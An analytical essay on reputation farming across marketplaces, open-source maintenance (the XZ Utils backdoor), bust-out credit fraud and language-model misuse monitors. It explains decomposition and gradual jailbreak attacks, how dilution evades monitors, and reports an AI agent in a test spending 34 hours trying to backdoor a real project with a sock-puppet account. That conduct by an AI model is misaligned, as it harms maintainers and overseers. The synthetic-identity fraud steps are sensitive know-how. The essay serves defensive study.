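Participants can escape a penalty by starting again under a new name, so no penalty can be worse for them than starting over. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population of players who meet at random, choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and can change names for free. Cooperation can still survive in this model if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have a record.

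Suppose an established seller earns €10 per sale, a newcomer earns €7, and a fraud brings in €200. Newcomers would have to accept the lower profit for 67 sales, losing €201 in total, to make it unprofitable to commit fraud and start again under a new identity. Honest newcomers lose the same amount. Friedman and Resnick proved that, when players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement in their model sustains significantly more cooperation than making newcomers accept worse terms at first.

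They also considered charging for names. An entry fee of €200 would let buyers trust newcomers immediately, but would keep out anyone who expected to sell only a few things. Alternatively, a central body could issue each person one free name that can't be replaced, using cryptography to avoid learning which name belonged to whom. Somebody would still have to check that nobody registered twice.

A seller can also recover a good reputation without taking a new name if the record is short. *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a seller whose customers see only a limited number of past dealings. Some sellers are always honest, and others are opportunists who can imitate them. An opportunist behaves well until the last fraud has dropped off the record, cheats when trust is highest, and starts again.

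Customers in the model who see a fraud on a seller's record know that the seller is an opportunist. They still trust the seller more as the fraud gets older, because they expect the good behaviour to last until the record is clean, and each hopes that the next fraud will hit somebody else.

In the earlier example, suppose a seller with a visible fraud also earns €7 per sale instead of €10. If the record shows the last 50 sales, one fraud costs the seller €150 in lost profit, so a fraud worth €200 pays every time. If the record shows the last 100 sales, the fraud costs €300 and no longer pays. But if a new account needs only 20 sales to reach full profit, the seller would abandon the old name and lose only €60, so the fraud would pay again. Lengthening the record therefore raises the penalty for fraud only until it equals the cost of a new identity.

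### Evidence from online marketplaces

On eBay, starting over under a new name appears to have cost sellers little. For *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards under the dealer's usual name and under new ones. Buyers would pay about 8% more when the dealer used the established name. On a €20 item that is €1.60, so a newcomer would need 125 sales to lose €200. In a smaller experiment, one or two negative ratings did not measurably change what buyers would pay a new seller.

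Cabral and Hortaçsu's *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010) followed eBay sellers over time. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing 5% to shrinking 8%. Later negative ratings arrived faster and did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. We would expect this if sellers were exploiting a reputation they no longer needed, but a business that is failing for ordinary reasons may also serve its last customers badly.

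Some sellers build a good record by buying fake reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked Amazon products whose sellers recruited fake reviewers through Facebook groups. Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were buying reviews. After they stopped, the average rating fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for new products. Reviews from genuine customers eventually corrected the score, but those customers had already bought the product.

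### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files that most versions of the Linux operating system include. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. Between 2021 and 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan earned Collin's trust and used it to insert a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the events from public records:

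| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Somebody opens a GitHub account for Jia Tan |
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends the project a first, harmless change |
| April to June 2022 | Other accounts complain about slow progress and call for a new maintainer |
| June 2022 | Collin describes Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes to the project directly |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
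| February 2024 | Jia Tan publishes a release containing the backdoor |
| 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund reveals it publicly |

The accounts that complained have no known history elsewhere and were probably fake. They made Collin's caution look like neglect when Jia Tan was the obvious person to take over some of the work, but they did not vouch for Jia Tan's code.

Once trusted, Jia Tan could change the code and also prepare the packages that Linux distributors download. Part of the backdoor was only in those packages, so a reader of the public code would have missed that part. Jia Tan had also become a contact for a Google service that automatically tests free software for bugs, and had switched off a feature in those tests that might have exposed preparations for the backdoor.

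The backdoor affected the program administrators use to log in to computers remotely. On certain systems, it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands without logging in. Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring database performance on a test machine when he noticed logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to XZ Utils. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other systems, but not the stable versions most servers run.

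If the backdoor had run faster, it might well have gone unnoticed for longer. No trust score would have helped, because Jia Tan's visible record was almost entirely good until the final attack. Jia Tan submitted useful work for 28 months before publishing the backdoor, much like the adversary that Salimitari and colleagues considered unrealistic, who is honest nearly all of the time. Making trust fall faster after misconduct is useful against somebody who needs to cheat repeatedly, but here a single success could have given access to a huge number of machines.

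### Contribution histories built by AI agents

Jia Tan's record took more than two years of skilled work to build, but some accounts try to fill their profiles with activity that takes less effort and contributes nothing. *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Solar Designer, 2024) discusses a warning from Bennett Pursell of the Linux Foundation about suspicious accounts that commented on or approved discussions and code changes that projects had already closed.

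AI agents can now contribute real work at low cost. In February 2026, a news report reposted on longform.social described an agent called Kai Gritun that was sending changes to well-known projects while advertising paid services. The security company Socket thought it was generating activity to look trustworthy. Its contributions were harmless, passed human review and improved the projects' software. Nothing in the report suggests that the agent was preparing an attack, but a reviewer could not have told it apart from one that was, since Jia Tan's early contributions were also harmless.

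Maintainers meanwhile have more to review. According to Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, more than 15% of the reports sent to the bug bounty for curl, a popular download tool, once described real vulnerabilities. From 2025 fewer than 5% did, a drop that curl's author blames on AI-generated reports. Reviewers this busy have good reason to look less closely at contributions from people they know.

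GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, has started to automate that preference. Since June 2026, projects have been able to limit how many proposed changes an outsider may have open at once. In *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, GitHub announced plans to exempt contributors automatically based on signals such as the age of an account or an earlier accepted change. According to Chiang, exemptions based on those two signals arrived on 28 October.

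These exemptions grant only modest trust, because somebody still has to approve each change. But an account's age and its accepted changes are weak evidence of good intentions. An attacker can open a hundred accounts today and wait for them to age, and an agent like Kai Gritun could earn the accepted changes. Chiang argues that such limits reduce the volume of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust, since malicious releases tend to come from accounts that projects already trust. Chiang's examples are XZ Utils and Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through trusted developers' accounts.

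An AI agent has also used fake identities to push malicious code, though without building a history first. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in a security test had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project unrelated to the test. It kept trying for 34 hours and used a second account to vouch for the first, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A bystander read the code and warned publicly that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. Neither account had a history with the project, so the incident does not show whether a reviewer would have read the code as carefully if it had come from a familiar contributor.

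## Borrowers who repay until their credit limits are high

A credit limit reflects how much a lender trusts a borrower. Card companies often give an unknown customer a low limit and raise it after months of punctual repayment. In bust-out fraud, a form of reputation farming, a borrower, often using an invented identity, repays on time until the limit is high, then spends all of it and disappears.

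### How an invented borrower gets a credit history

A synthetic identity combines real and false details, such as a child's Social Security number (which US lenders use to identify people) and an invented name and birth date. *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (Federal Reserve, 2019) describes how such an identity gets a credit record. The fraudster applies for a card, and the lender checks with a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. The bureau has no record of the applicant, so the lender typically refuses. But the bureau opens a file in response to the inquiry, and that file looks like evidence that the person exists. The fraudster keeps applying until a lender accepts.

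A fraudster can also benefit from someone else's credit history by being added to their card account as an authorised user, who inherits some of the cardholder's good record. The Federal Reserve cites an estimate that fraudsters use this shortcut for nearly half of synthetic identities. On criminal marketplaces, a Social Security number sold for about $1 and a full bundle of personal details for $30, so the main obstacle to creating a new identity is the time it takes to build a record.

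### Why good repayment misleads the lender

A credit-scoring model is trained on past borrowers, and most people who paid reliably last year will pay reliably next year. A fraudster who is building up a credit limit pays just as punctually, so the model treats preparation for the fraud as evidence of good credit.

Conventional fraud-detection models failed to flag 85% to 95% of likely synthetic applicants, according to *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (Federal Reserve, 2019). A thief who uses a real person's credit has to hurry because the victim will notice strange charges, but a synthetic borrower's statements go only to the fraudster, who can wait for months or years. The same paper cites a finding by the credit bureau TransUnion that lenders had written off less than 30% of accounts with likely synthetic owners. Most of the other account holders were behaving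 like normal customers at the time. A synthetic borrower with a high credit score may receive a pre-approved offer for another card.

Many lenders then record the unpaid debt as an ordinary default. The next model is trained on records in which a few good payers default for no visible reason, and the lender has no cause to look for other accounts at the same address. Credit bureaus delete an ordinary default after seven years, and the fraudster can then try to use the identity again.

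*Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (Federal Reserve, 2020) describes fraudsters who don't wait seven years for bad entries to expire. They claim to be victims of identity theft and flood the bureaus with disputes. If a lender doesn't respond within four days, the bureau must delete the bad entry. The rule exists to help real victims, but it also lets an attacker choose when the entry is deleted.

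### The New Jersey ring

In February 2013, US prosecutors charged 18 people with running one of the largest card frauds the Justice Department had ever prosecuted. *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, reports more than 7,000 false identities, over 25,000 cards, more than 1,800 mailing addresses and over $200 million in confirmed losses. That is between three and four cards and about $28,600 in losses per identity. The ring spent millions of dollars on addresses and credit reports, but even $7 million would have been only $1,000 per identity.

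Prosecutors divided the scheme into three stages. The ring would "make up" an identity with forged documents and a credit file, "pump up" its credit, and "run up" large debts that nobody repaid. Tahir Lodhi, who led the ring, admitted all of this when he pleaded guilty later that year, according to *Leader Of International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam Pleads Guilty*, from the same office.

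In the second stage, the ring made small purchases and regular payments to raise low credit limits, as the Federal Reserve's summary of the complaint describes. It also set up sham companies that reported invented credit histories to the bureaus, including debts that the false customers had supposedly paid off. Some of the companies backdated accounts to make the customers look long-standing. A lender who checked the bureau's file was therefore relying on a record that the attacker could write to. The same weakness let patient attackers shift the engine monitor's reference.

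The ring turned the limits into cash by charging the cards at its own sham companies or at complicit jewellery shops, which split the proceeds with it. When a payment processor shut down a sham company's account for fraud, the ring opened another company.

The prosecutors' announcements do not give the time the ring spent building up each account. The Fraud Practice, a consultancy, puts it at several months in its summary, *Increased Credit Limits with Fake Identities Stealing $200 Million*. Sources differ on how long the whole scheme lasted. The Federal Reserve says over ten years, while American Banker's *Credit Card Crime Ring Stole $200 Million, Prosecutors Say* reports that it began in 2007 or earlier.

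It is also unclear what first exposed the ring. The FBI investigated for more than 18 months before the arrests, and card companies helped it work out which accounts were real. Bill Kresse, a fraud researcher, told Bobkoff of NPR that with so few card issuers, somebody should have noticed the pattern earlier. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, announced in *Two Men Sentenced To Prison In International $200 Million Credit Card Fraud* that a judge had sentenced the last two of 22 defendants in January 2018.

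The complaint in a smaller case, *United States of America v. Shahid Akhtar* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019), alleges that four men kept cards in good standing just long enough to establish creditworthiness. One defendant made payments on a card in May and July 2018. Two weeks after the second payment, somebody charged $1,250 to it at a sham company. The complaint puts total losses at more than $2.5 million.

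### What slower limits and caps change

Suppose a fraudster spends $300 to create an identity and get its first card, then $50 a month on a mailbox, a phone and the work of making payments. The small purchases cost almost nothing extra, because the fraudster can keep or resell the goods. The card starts with a limit of $500. At the bust-out, the fraudster turns half of the limit into cash, since stolen goods sell at a discount and complicit shops take a share. These figures are invented, but they show what the lender's rule does to the fraudster's profit:

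| How the lender raises the limit | Limit after 12 months | Profit after 12 months | Profit after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3 months, up to $8,000 | $8,000 | $3,100 | $2,500 |
| Doubles every 6 months, up to $8,000 | $2,000 | $100 | $2,500 |
| Doubles every 3 months, but stays at $1,000 until the lender has verified the borrower | $1,000 | −$400 | −$1,000 |

If credit limits grow more slowly, a fraudster can still reach the same $8,000 limit by waiting another year, which costs only $600 in upkeep. Slower growth therefore looks more effective after one year than it is. The delay helps more if the lender keeps looking for fraud in the meantime. If the lender finds and closes 3% of synthetic accounts each month, the fraudster's average profit falls from about $1,965 with fast growth to about $760 with slow growth.

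The cap works differently because waiting doesn't raise it. The fraudster's best option is to bust out after three months, for a profit of $50. But the cap applies to each card separately. With four cards from four lenders, each capped at $1,000, a fraudster using one identity would take in $2,000 after three months, against costs of $450 if the extra cards cost nothing to obtain. To prevent this, lenders would have to count the total credit on a borrower's file, including cards from their competitors.

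Raising credit limits slowly is also a weaker defence when fraudsters can maintain accounts more cheaply. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* warns that criminals can use generative AI to run realistic transactions across many banks, build up accounts and adjust their behaviour when it triggers alerts. If automation cut monthly upkeep from $50 to $10, the extra year would cost the fraudster $120 instead of $600.

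Lenders may still prefer generous limits. Suppose an honest customer brings in $150 more profit with an $8,000 limit than with a $1,000 one, while a bust-out costs the lender the whole limit, or $7,000 more. The software company SentiLink, which the Federal Reserve cites, found synthetic identities in 0.3% to 0.6% of new accounts, and estimated that the rate could be as high as 2.7% at some institutions. Among 1,000 new customers, the sums are:

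| Synthetic share | Extra profit from honest customers | Extra fraud losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $149,100 | $42,000 |
| 2.7% | $145,950 | $189,000 |

At the lower rate, a lender that knows about the fraud would still raise everyone's limit. A cap that ends with verification is more attractive than a permanent one because the lender keeps most of the honest business.

Lenders already give risky borrowers less credit. According to KBRA's *Credit Card Boom Slows as Borrower Quality Remains Resilient*, a Philadelphia Fed survey of large banks found that people with credit scores below 660 received 16.4% of new card accounts but only 3.8% of the new credit in the last quarter of 2025. Their average limit on a new card was therefore about a fifth of everyone else's. These lower limits contain the damage from borrowers with poor records, but bust-out fraudsters work to build good records.

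### How large the problem is

Private firms produced the main loss estimates, and central banks repeat them. The Federal Reserve's 2019 papers use a figure from the consultancy Auriemma Group, and the Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) uses one from FiVerity, an anti-fraud company. ABA Banking Journal's *Report finds lenders increasingly targeted by fake identity scams* (2024) gives TransUnion's estimate. The newest figures, from the research firm Datos Insights, appear in Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* and Mitek Systems' *The business impact of synthetic identity fraud*.

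| Estimate by | Period | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auriemma | 2016 | Losses of US lenders, without car loans or store cards | $6 billion |
| FiVerity | 2023 | Losses from synthetic identity fraud | over $35 billion |
| TransUnion | mid-2024 | What US lenders could lose on such accounts | $3.2 billion |
| Datos Insights | 2025 | US losses on unsecured credit | $2.94 billion |
| Datos Insights | 2026, projected | US losses on unsecured credit | $3.12 billion |

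The highest estimate is about twelve times the 2025 one, and differences in scope probably explain much of that. The growth rates also vary. Datos Insights' estimates of losses rose from $1.8 billion in 2020 to $2.94 billion in 2025, or about 10% a year, but both Biometric Update and Mitek, which sells identity checks, give the rate as roughly 16%. *What Is Real?* cites a report that synthetic identity fraud increased eightfold worldwide in 2025, a figure that must measure something very different from US credit losses.

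Better accounting would narrow the range. The Federal Reserve's *Data Strategy for Reporting Synthetic Identity Fraud* says the scope of this fraud is unclear because lenders misreport many of the losses as credit losses. A 2026 survey of risk officers by Federal Reserve Financial Services breaks fraud down by payment type, with debit cards and cheques reported most often, so it does not show how much involved invented borrowers.

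Coalesce, an AI company, estimated that synthetic identities account for less than 1% of the loans in a portfolio but slightly more than 20% of its losses. The company's data came from smaller institutions, so the Federal Reserve warns that the estimate may not represent the whole industry.

### Links between accounts

A fraudster can give each invented borrower a clean payment history, but giving each one a separate address, device and place to shop costs more. Link analysis is a search for what supposedly unrelated accounts have in common. In the 2019 case, investigators found the same man's photograph on driving licences in different names. They also traced an application to an internet address at the apartment complex where another defendant lived, and found that cards in several names had been used to pay the same sham company.

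The New Jersey ring shared its resources even more widely. Its 7,000 identities used about 1,800 addresses, nearly four identities to an address, but a single lender might not have noticed. If 20 lenders had each issued an equal share of the ring's 25,000 cards, each would have issued fewer than one card per address on average. The ring had only about 80 sham companies, however, so even if each card paid just one of them, each lender would have seen an average of about 16 of its own cards at each company. But a lender may see those links only when the ring starts to run up debts, whereas it can see a shared address when someone applies.

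Companies that serve many banks can compare accounts across all of them. Linking accounts also helps after a bust-out, because accounts under the same identity are likely to default at around the same time. The lender can quickly freeze the remaining accounts, but only if it has recognised the first loss as fraud.

There is little published evidence for automated detection. A credit union told the Federal Reserve that its machine-learning tool flagged about 85% of applications from synthetic identities in early tests, but the Federal Reserve's paper does not give the false-positive rate. If 60 of 10,000 applications were synthetic, the tool would catch 51. It would also flag 99 honest applicants at a false-positive rate of 1%, or 497 at 5%. The 85% figure can cover only synthetic identities that somebody eventually recognised, so it may leave out the best disguised ones.

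### Checking identities and holding back credit

The US Social Security Administration can tell a lender whether an applicant's name, Social Security number and birth date match its records. It began offering this check electronically in June 2020, and the applicant must consent to it. A year of perfect payments does not change the result, so this defence does not relax with time.

The check would probably have stopped most of the New Jersey ring's identities, which combined invented details with numbers that the government had not yet issued. In the 2019 case, it should have exposed the children's numbers that the defendants allegedly paired with false names or birth dates. But one card in that case carried a number and birth date that appeared authentic, so the check might have passed it. Experts whom the Federal Reserve interviewed expect fraudsters to shift toward using a real person's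 full details with the fraudster's own phone number and address.

At launch, only financial institutions and their agents could use the service, and lenders could use it only for new accounts. Fraudsters could therefore still build identities elsewhere, and credit limits could keep rising on accounts opened before the check existed.

Some lenders also restore a customer's credit before a payment has cleared. A fraudster who has reached a $20,000 credit limit can send a worthless payment of $20,000, spend the restored credit and leave with $40,000 in total. ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, describes a New Jersey case in which the defendants allegedly used bad cheques this way. If the lender waits for the payment to clear before restoring credit, the loss cannot exceed the limit. That seems clear without an experiment, but honest customers who need to reuse their credit quickly would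 have to wait.

### People with thin credit files

Many honest people look like synthetic borrowers. The Federal Reserve mentions immigrants and people who have recently left poverty or prison, who may have a short credit history at an age when most people have a long one. Suppose that out of 10,000 applicants, 500 have thin files for honest reasons and another 60 have thin files because they are synthetic. A lender that refused everyone with a thin file would turn away more than eight honest people for each fraudster. TransUnion's group of likely synthetic borrowers, most of whom were still paying normally, may have included some real people.

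Some warning signs will become less useful. The Federal Reserve's list includes Social Security numbers issued after 2011, when the government started assigning them at random. Such a number is suspicious for a supposed 40-year-old who grew up in the United States, but not for a recent immigrant. From 2029, it will also be normal for 18-year-olds applying for their first card.

Checking identities with the Social Security Administration is fairer to these groups, because a new immigrant's number can match the records on the first day. The check still produces errors, for example when Robert applies as Bob, and the Federal Reserve notes that these can be hard for customers to fix. If the cap were lifted only after verification, Bob would be stuck at $1,000 until somebody corrected the mismatch, however reliably he repaid.

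Lenders also have commercial reasons to accept people with limited credit histories. Orrick's *Trends and Takeaways from the 2025 Credit CARD Act Report* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the US consumer finance regulator, says that AI and new kinds of data are helping these people get credit, and that AI is also making fraud more frequent and more serious.

Weak checks also harm honest people. Credit bureaus and lenders generally presume that the first person to borrow under a Social Security number is its rightful owner. If a fraudster has used a child's number, the child may not find out until applying for a student loan at 18, and then has to prove that the earlier borrower was the impostor.

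## Language-model monitors that forget or retrain

A monitor for an AI system can miss misuse spread over many messages if it checks one message at a time.

A misuse monitor is a separate program that reads the messages between a user and a language model and flags or blocks anything harmful. It backs up the model's training, which already makes the model refuse many harmful requests. The simplest monitor is a filter, often a small language model, that labels each message safe or unsafe and keeps no record of it.

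Such a filter has little chance of stopping a decomposition attack, because each part of the task looks harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, give the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used a language model at each stage of recruitment. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. No single request revealed the fraud, so the provider had to look at many sequences of requests together.

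### What splitting a task achieves

Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker can use both a weak model without safeguards, which runs on the attacker's own computer, and a strong commercial model that refuses harmful requests. The attacker splits the task into parts and has the strong model answer them. The weak model then combines the answers on the attacker's computer, so the strong model's provider never sees that step.

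To measure how much the strong model helps, the researchers needed questions that weak models could not answer and safety-trained models refused. Existing tests were unsuitable. Two versions of Claude answered over 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset without refusing. The researchers therefore had a model write 4,800 new candidates, and only 50 biology questions passed all their checks. The table gives the share of these multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly, with at most 12 requests per question:

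| Model | Asked directly | Gradual jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 21% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 65% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 13% | 51% |

Refusals count as wrong answers, so some scores are below chance. Decomposition had the largest effect on the models that refused most, but it did not always get past their safeguards. GPT-5, for example, answered only 48% of the individual parts in the standard version of the attack.

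Gradual jailbreaks are an older method. The user starts with harmless questions and escalates in small steps until the model gives an answer it would have refused at the start. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described Crescendo, the version in the table, in 2024. It works like frog-boiling, with the conversation so far as the baseline. It was effective against several models from 2024 and early 2025, but much less so against GPT-5, the newest model in the revised paper. Newer models have come out since, so it is uncertain how well it works now. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that it is also easier to monitor than decomposition, because its later messages are recognisably harmful.

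### Keeping the newest queries or the worst

Brown and colleagues rated detectors by their AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Llama Guard 3, a standard filter, scored 0.60 on the parts of decomposed requests. Extra training on a fifth of the test data raised that score to 0.76 and raised its score on ordinary jailbreak prompts from 0.71 to 0.89.

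The 0.76 is probably optimistic, because the same model split the tasks in both the training data and the test. But a perfect score may not have been possible, because the researchers labelled a message harmful if it came from a question that models refused, and someone with a harmless purpose might send exactly the same message.

A stateful monitor can instead look for a pattern across queries. The researchers first tried one that read only a user's most recent queries, fewer than 100, because the classifier could not process more at once. It worked well when half of the queries were harmful, but a simulated attacker defeated it by mixing harmful queries with many more harmless ones.

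The second monitor kept the 30 queries that the trained filter had scored as most suspicious, however old they were. Whenever the user sent a new query, a language model read the list and decided whether the user was pursuing something harmful. If so, the system refused all further requests from that user.

A rolling window keeps only the newest queries, so an attacker can push out a harmful query by sending harmless ones. To displace a harmful query from a list of the worst queries, the attacker has to send something that looks more suspicious. How much the list helps depends on how well the filter ranks individual queries.

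Suppose the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless queries follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves determines the filter's AUC. If a user spreads eight harmful queries evenly over a history, these are the average numbers that each kind of monitor would hold:

| Queries in the history | Harmful ones among the newest 30 | Among the worst 30, filter AUC 0.76 | Among the worst 30, filter AUC 0.89 |
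|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 4,000 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

When the history is long, the list of worst queries holds several times as much evidence as the window. Dilution still weakens the list, because some of the thousands of harmless queries will score highly by chance and take up places on it.

The same effect counts against honest users. With an AUC of 0.76, the average harmful query scores one standard deviation above the average harmless one. After 4,000 harmless queries, an honest user's 30 highest-scoring queries would all score at least about 2.4 standard deviations above the harmless average. Since nothing on the list expires, its scores rise the longer somebody uses the service.

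The experiment simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 queries. Llama 3, a general model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.71 on single queries and 0.86 on lists of up to 30 queries per user. The much smaller Llama Guard improved from 0.76 to 0.79. Because the comparison is between single queries and lists, it doesn't show how much it helps to keep the worst queries instead of the newest. Dilution still raised the false-positive rate significantly for every classifier tested.

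An AUC of 0.86 is also too low to justify blocking people automatically. If users' scores follow bell curves too, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest users would catch about 21% of those who misuse the service. Because attackers are rare, most of the people it blocked would be honest. A provider could more reasonably use the score to choose accounts for closer review. The list also covers only one account, so an attacker who switches accounts starts with an empty list.

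An experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026), cited by Pramod and colleagues, is separate evidence that a longer history is not enough by itself. The attacker was an AI coding agent that spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that only saw more of the history missed the task, but one that tracked how suspicion built up from change to change caught it.

### The harm window

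Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) designed a sequential monitor for single conversations. After each request, it estimates the probability of a harmful goal from everything the user has asked so far, and stops the conversation once that probability passes a threshold. According to Pramod and colleagues, small models with carefully written instructions did this better than reasoning models that cost far more to run. Mixing in random harmless requests made the attacks harder to recognise.

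This monitor retains the whole conversation until it ends. But Chen and colleagues counted a flag as correct if it came any time up to the request that made the harmful goal achievable, so a monitor that flagged an attack at the first message, before there was any real evidence, would have received full credit.

Pramod and colleagues at Oxford built a benchmark that measures timing more strictly. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks with tools such as email and web search. The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups on it, some based on Chen and colleagues' instructions.

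A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls inside the harm window. The window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes when the agent carries out the attacker's final goal.

In one 72-message transcript, the user leads an agent step by step through the theft of a company's financial data. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, but the draft does no harm because nobody receives it. The agent commits to sending the email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so the window runs between those two messages. Most windows are shorter, with a median of 10 messages for decomposition attacks.

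The researchers let each monitor flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. These are some of the results on decomposition attacks when Gemma 4, an open model from Google, did the monitoring:

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Attacks flagged at any time | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, with no history | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent behind the whole conversation | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
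| The user's intent, with Chen and colleagues' basic instructions | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotations from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor in the last row calls the model twice, first to pick out suspicious passages and then to judge only those passages and the user's first request. Like the list of 30 worst queries, this method keeps the strongest evidence and discards the rest.

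The timing figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best threshold for each monitor after seeing the results. When they set thresholds beforehand on a separate sample of harmless transcripts, the quotation monitor was on time in 36% of attacks, the monitor without any history in 33%, and the monitor that judged actions in context in only 26%.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. At the thresholds set beforehand, the first flag came too late in at most 3% of attacks. The researchers examined 21 early flags. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message, which the window excludes by definition. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had no reasonable basis.

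A monitor that stops an attack during preparation has prevented the harm, so the poor timing scores are not evidence that a slow attacker can evade these monitors. But stopping early would also interrupt honest people whose work looks like preparation, such as authorized security testers. The 10% limit probably understates how often they would be interrupted, because the harmless transcripts were of ordinary tasks.

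The researchers also made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where the harm would have begun. With most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts because of the earlier steps. Most versions of the intent monitor gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10, apparently because the refusal named the harmful purpose. Pramod and colleagues count all of these flags as false alarms, but a provider might disagree, since the user was still attempting an attack.

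Judging actions had a clearer advantage against prompt injection, in which someone hides a harmful instruction in an email or other material the agent reads. The harmless transcripts also contained such instructions, but the agent ignored them. The intent monitor could hardly tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.52, while the action monitor scored 0.985.

### How far the benchmark results carry

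Dilution had little effect in this benchmark. The researchers made a second set of attacks with a 50% chance of a harmless request between each pair of harmful ones, and the share that monitors flagged fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points. But an attacker could use much heavier dilution against a rolling window, and most of the monitors tested still received the whole conversation.

If a monitor rereads the whole conversation at each new message, a conversation ten times as long requires about 100 times as much reading. The monitor could not cover months of a user's activity this way, so it would need some rule for discarding evidence.

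Even the monitor without any history did far better on these agent transcripts than Llama Guard did on decomposed biology questions. This is probably because the agents carry out the harmful plan themselves, so some of their actions are visibly harmful. In the biology test, the attacker only collects information and combines it elsewhere. High scores on agent transcripts therefore do not show that monitors can recognise decomposition from a series of questions alone.

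A 10% false-positive limit is also far too loose for a large service. At 2%, Gemma had no usable threshold in five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type.

The transcripts are artificial as well. One model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results for the decomposition attacks, and another marked where the harm began. A third model independently marked 40 of the transcripts and chose the same message as the second model in 27.

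The attackers did not adapt to the monitors in the main tests. In a small extra experiment, a model reworded transcripts to get them past a monitor and succeeded with at most 5 of 40. The model could not change what the agent did, so a real attacker would have many more options. Pramod and colleagues accept that good results on the benchmark are not evidence of robustness against a deliberate adversary.

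### A filter that retrains on new threats

Fixed filters become outdated as attackers find new ways to word their requests. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-updating guardrail, a filter that the security company Sangfor retrains whenever a new kind of threat gets through. The system has been in commercial use since April 2026.

An update starts when someone discovers a new jailbreak technique or a type of harmful content that the filter never learned to recognise. Sangfor's security team learns about new techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and forums. Customers report most of the gaps in content, but an automatic check also searches for them. It measures how far each conversation is from the ten most similar training examples and keeps the conversations that are unusually distant. Once at least 30 of these form a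 group, the check sends the group to the security team.

A person then decides whether the group is a new threat, noise, or a harmless change in traffic. After that, the process is mostly automatic. Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless, and check the labels. The system drops some of the examples that the current filter already handles well, then trains a new filter from the original base model on the examples it has kept from this and earlier updates.

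Before the new filter goes into use, it must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat may drop by no more than 5 points. The score combines missed attacks and false alarms. If two attempts fail, people take over.

An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. On requests for help with gambling, for example, the share of harmful messages it caught rose from 43% to 99%.

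Updates can also loosen the filter. The original version wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts, while a retrained one flagged under 2% and caught just as many harmful prompts. That update was an improvement, but an attacker would want one that makes the filter flag fewer harmful prompts.

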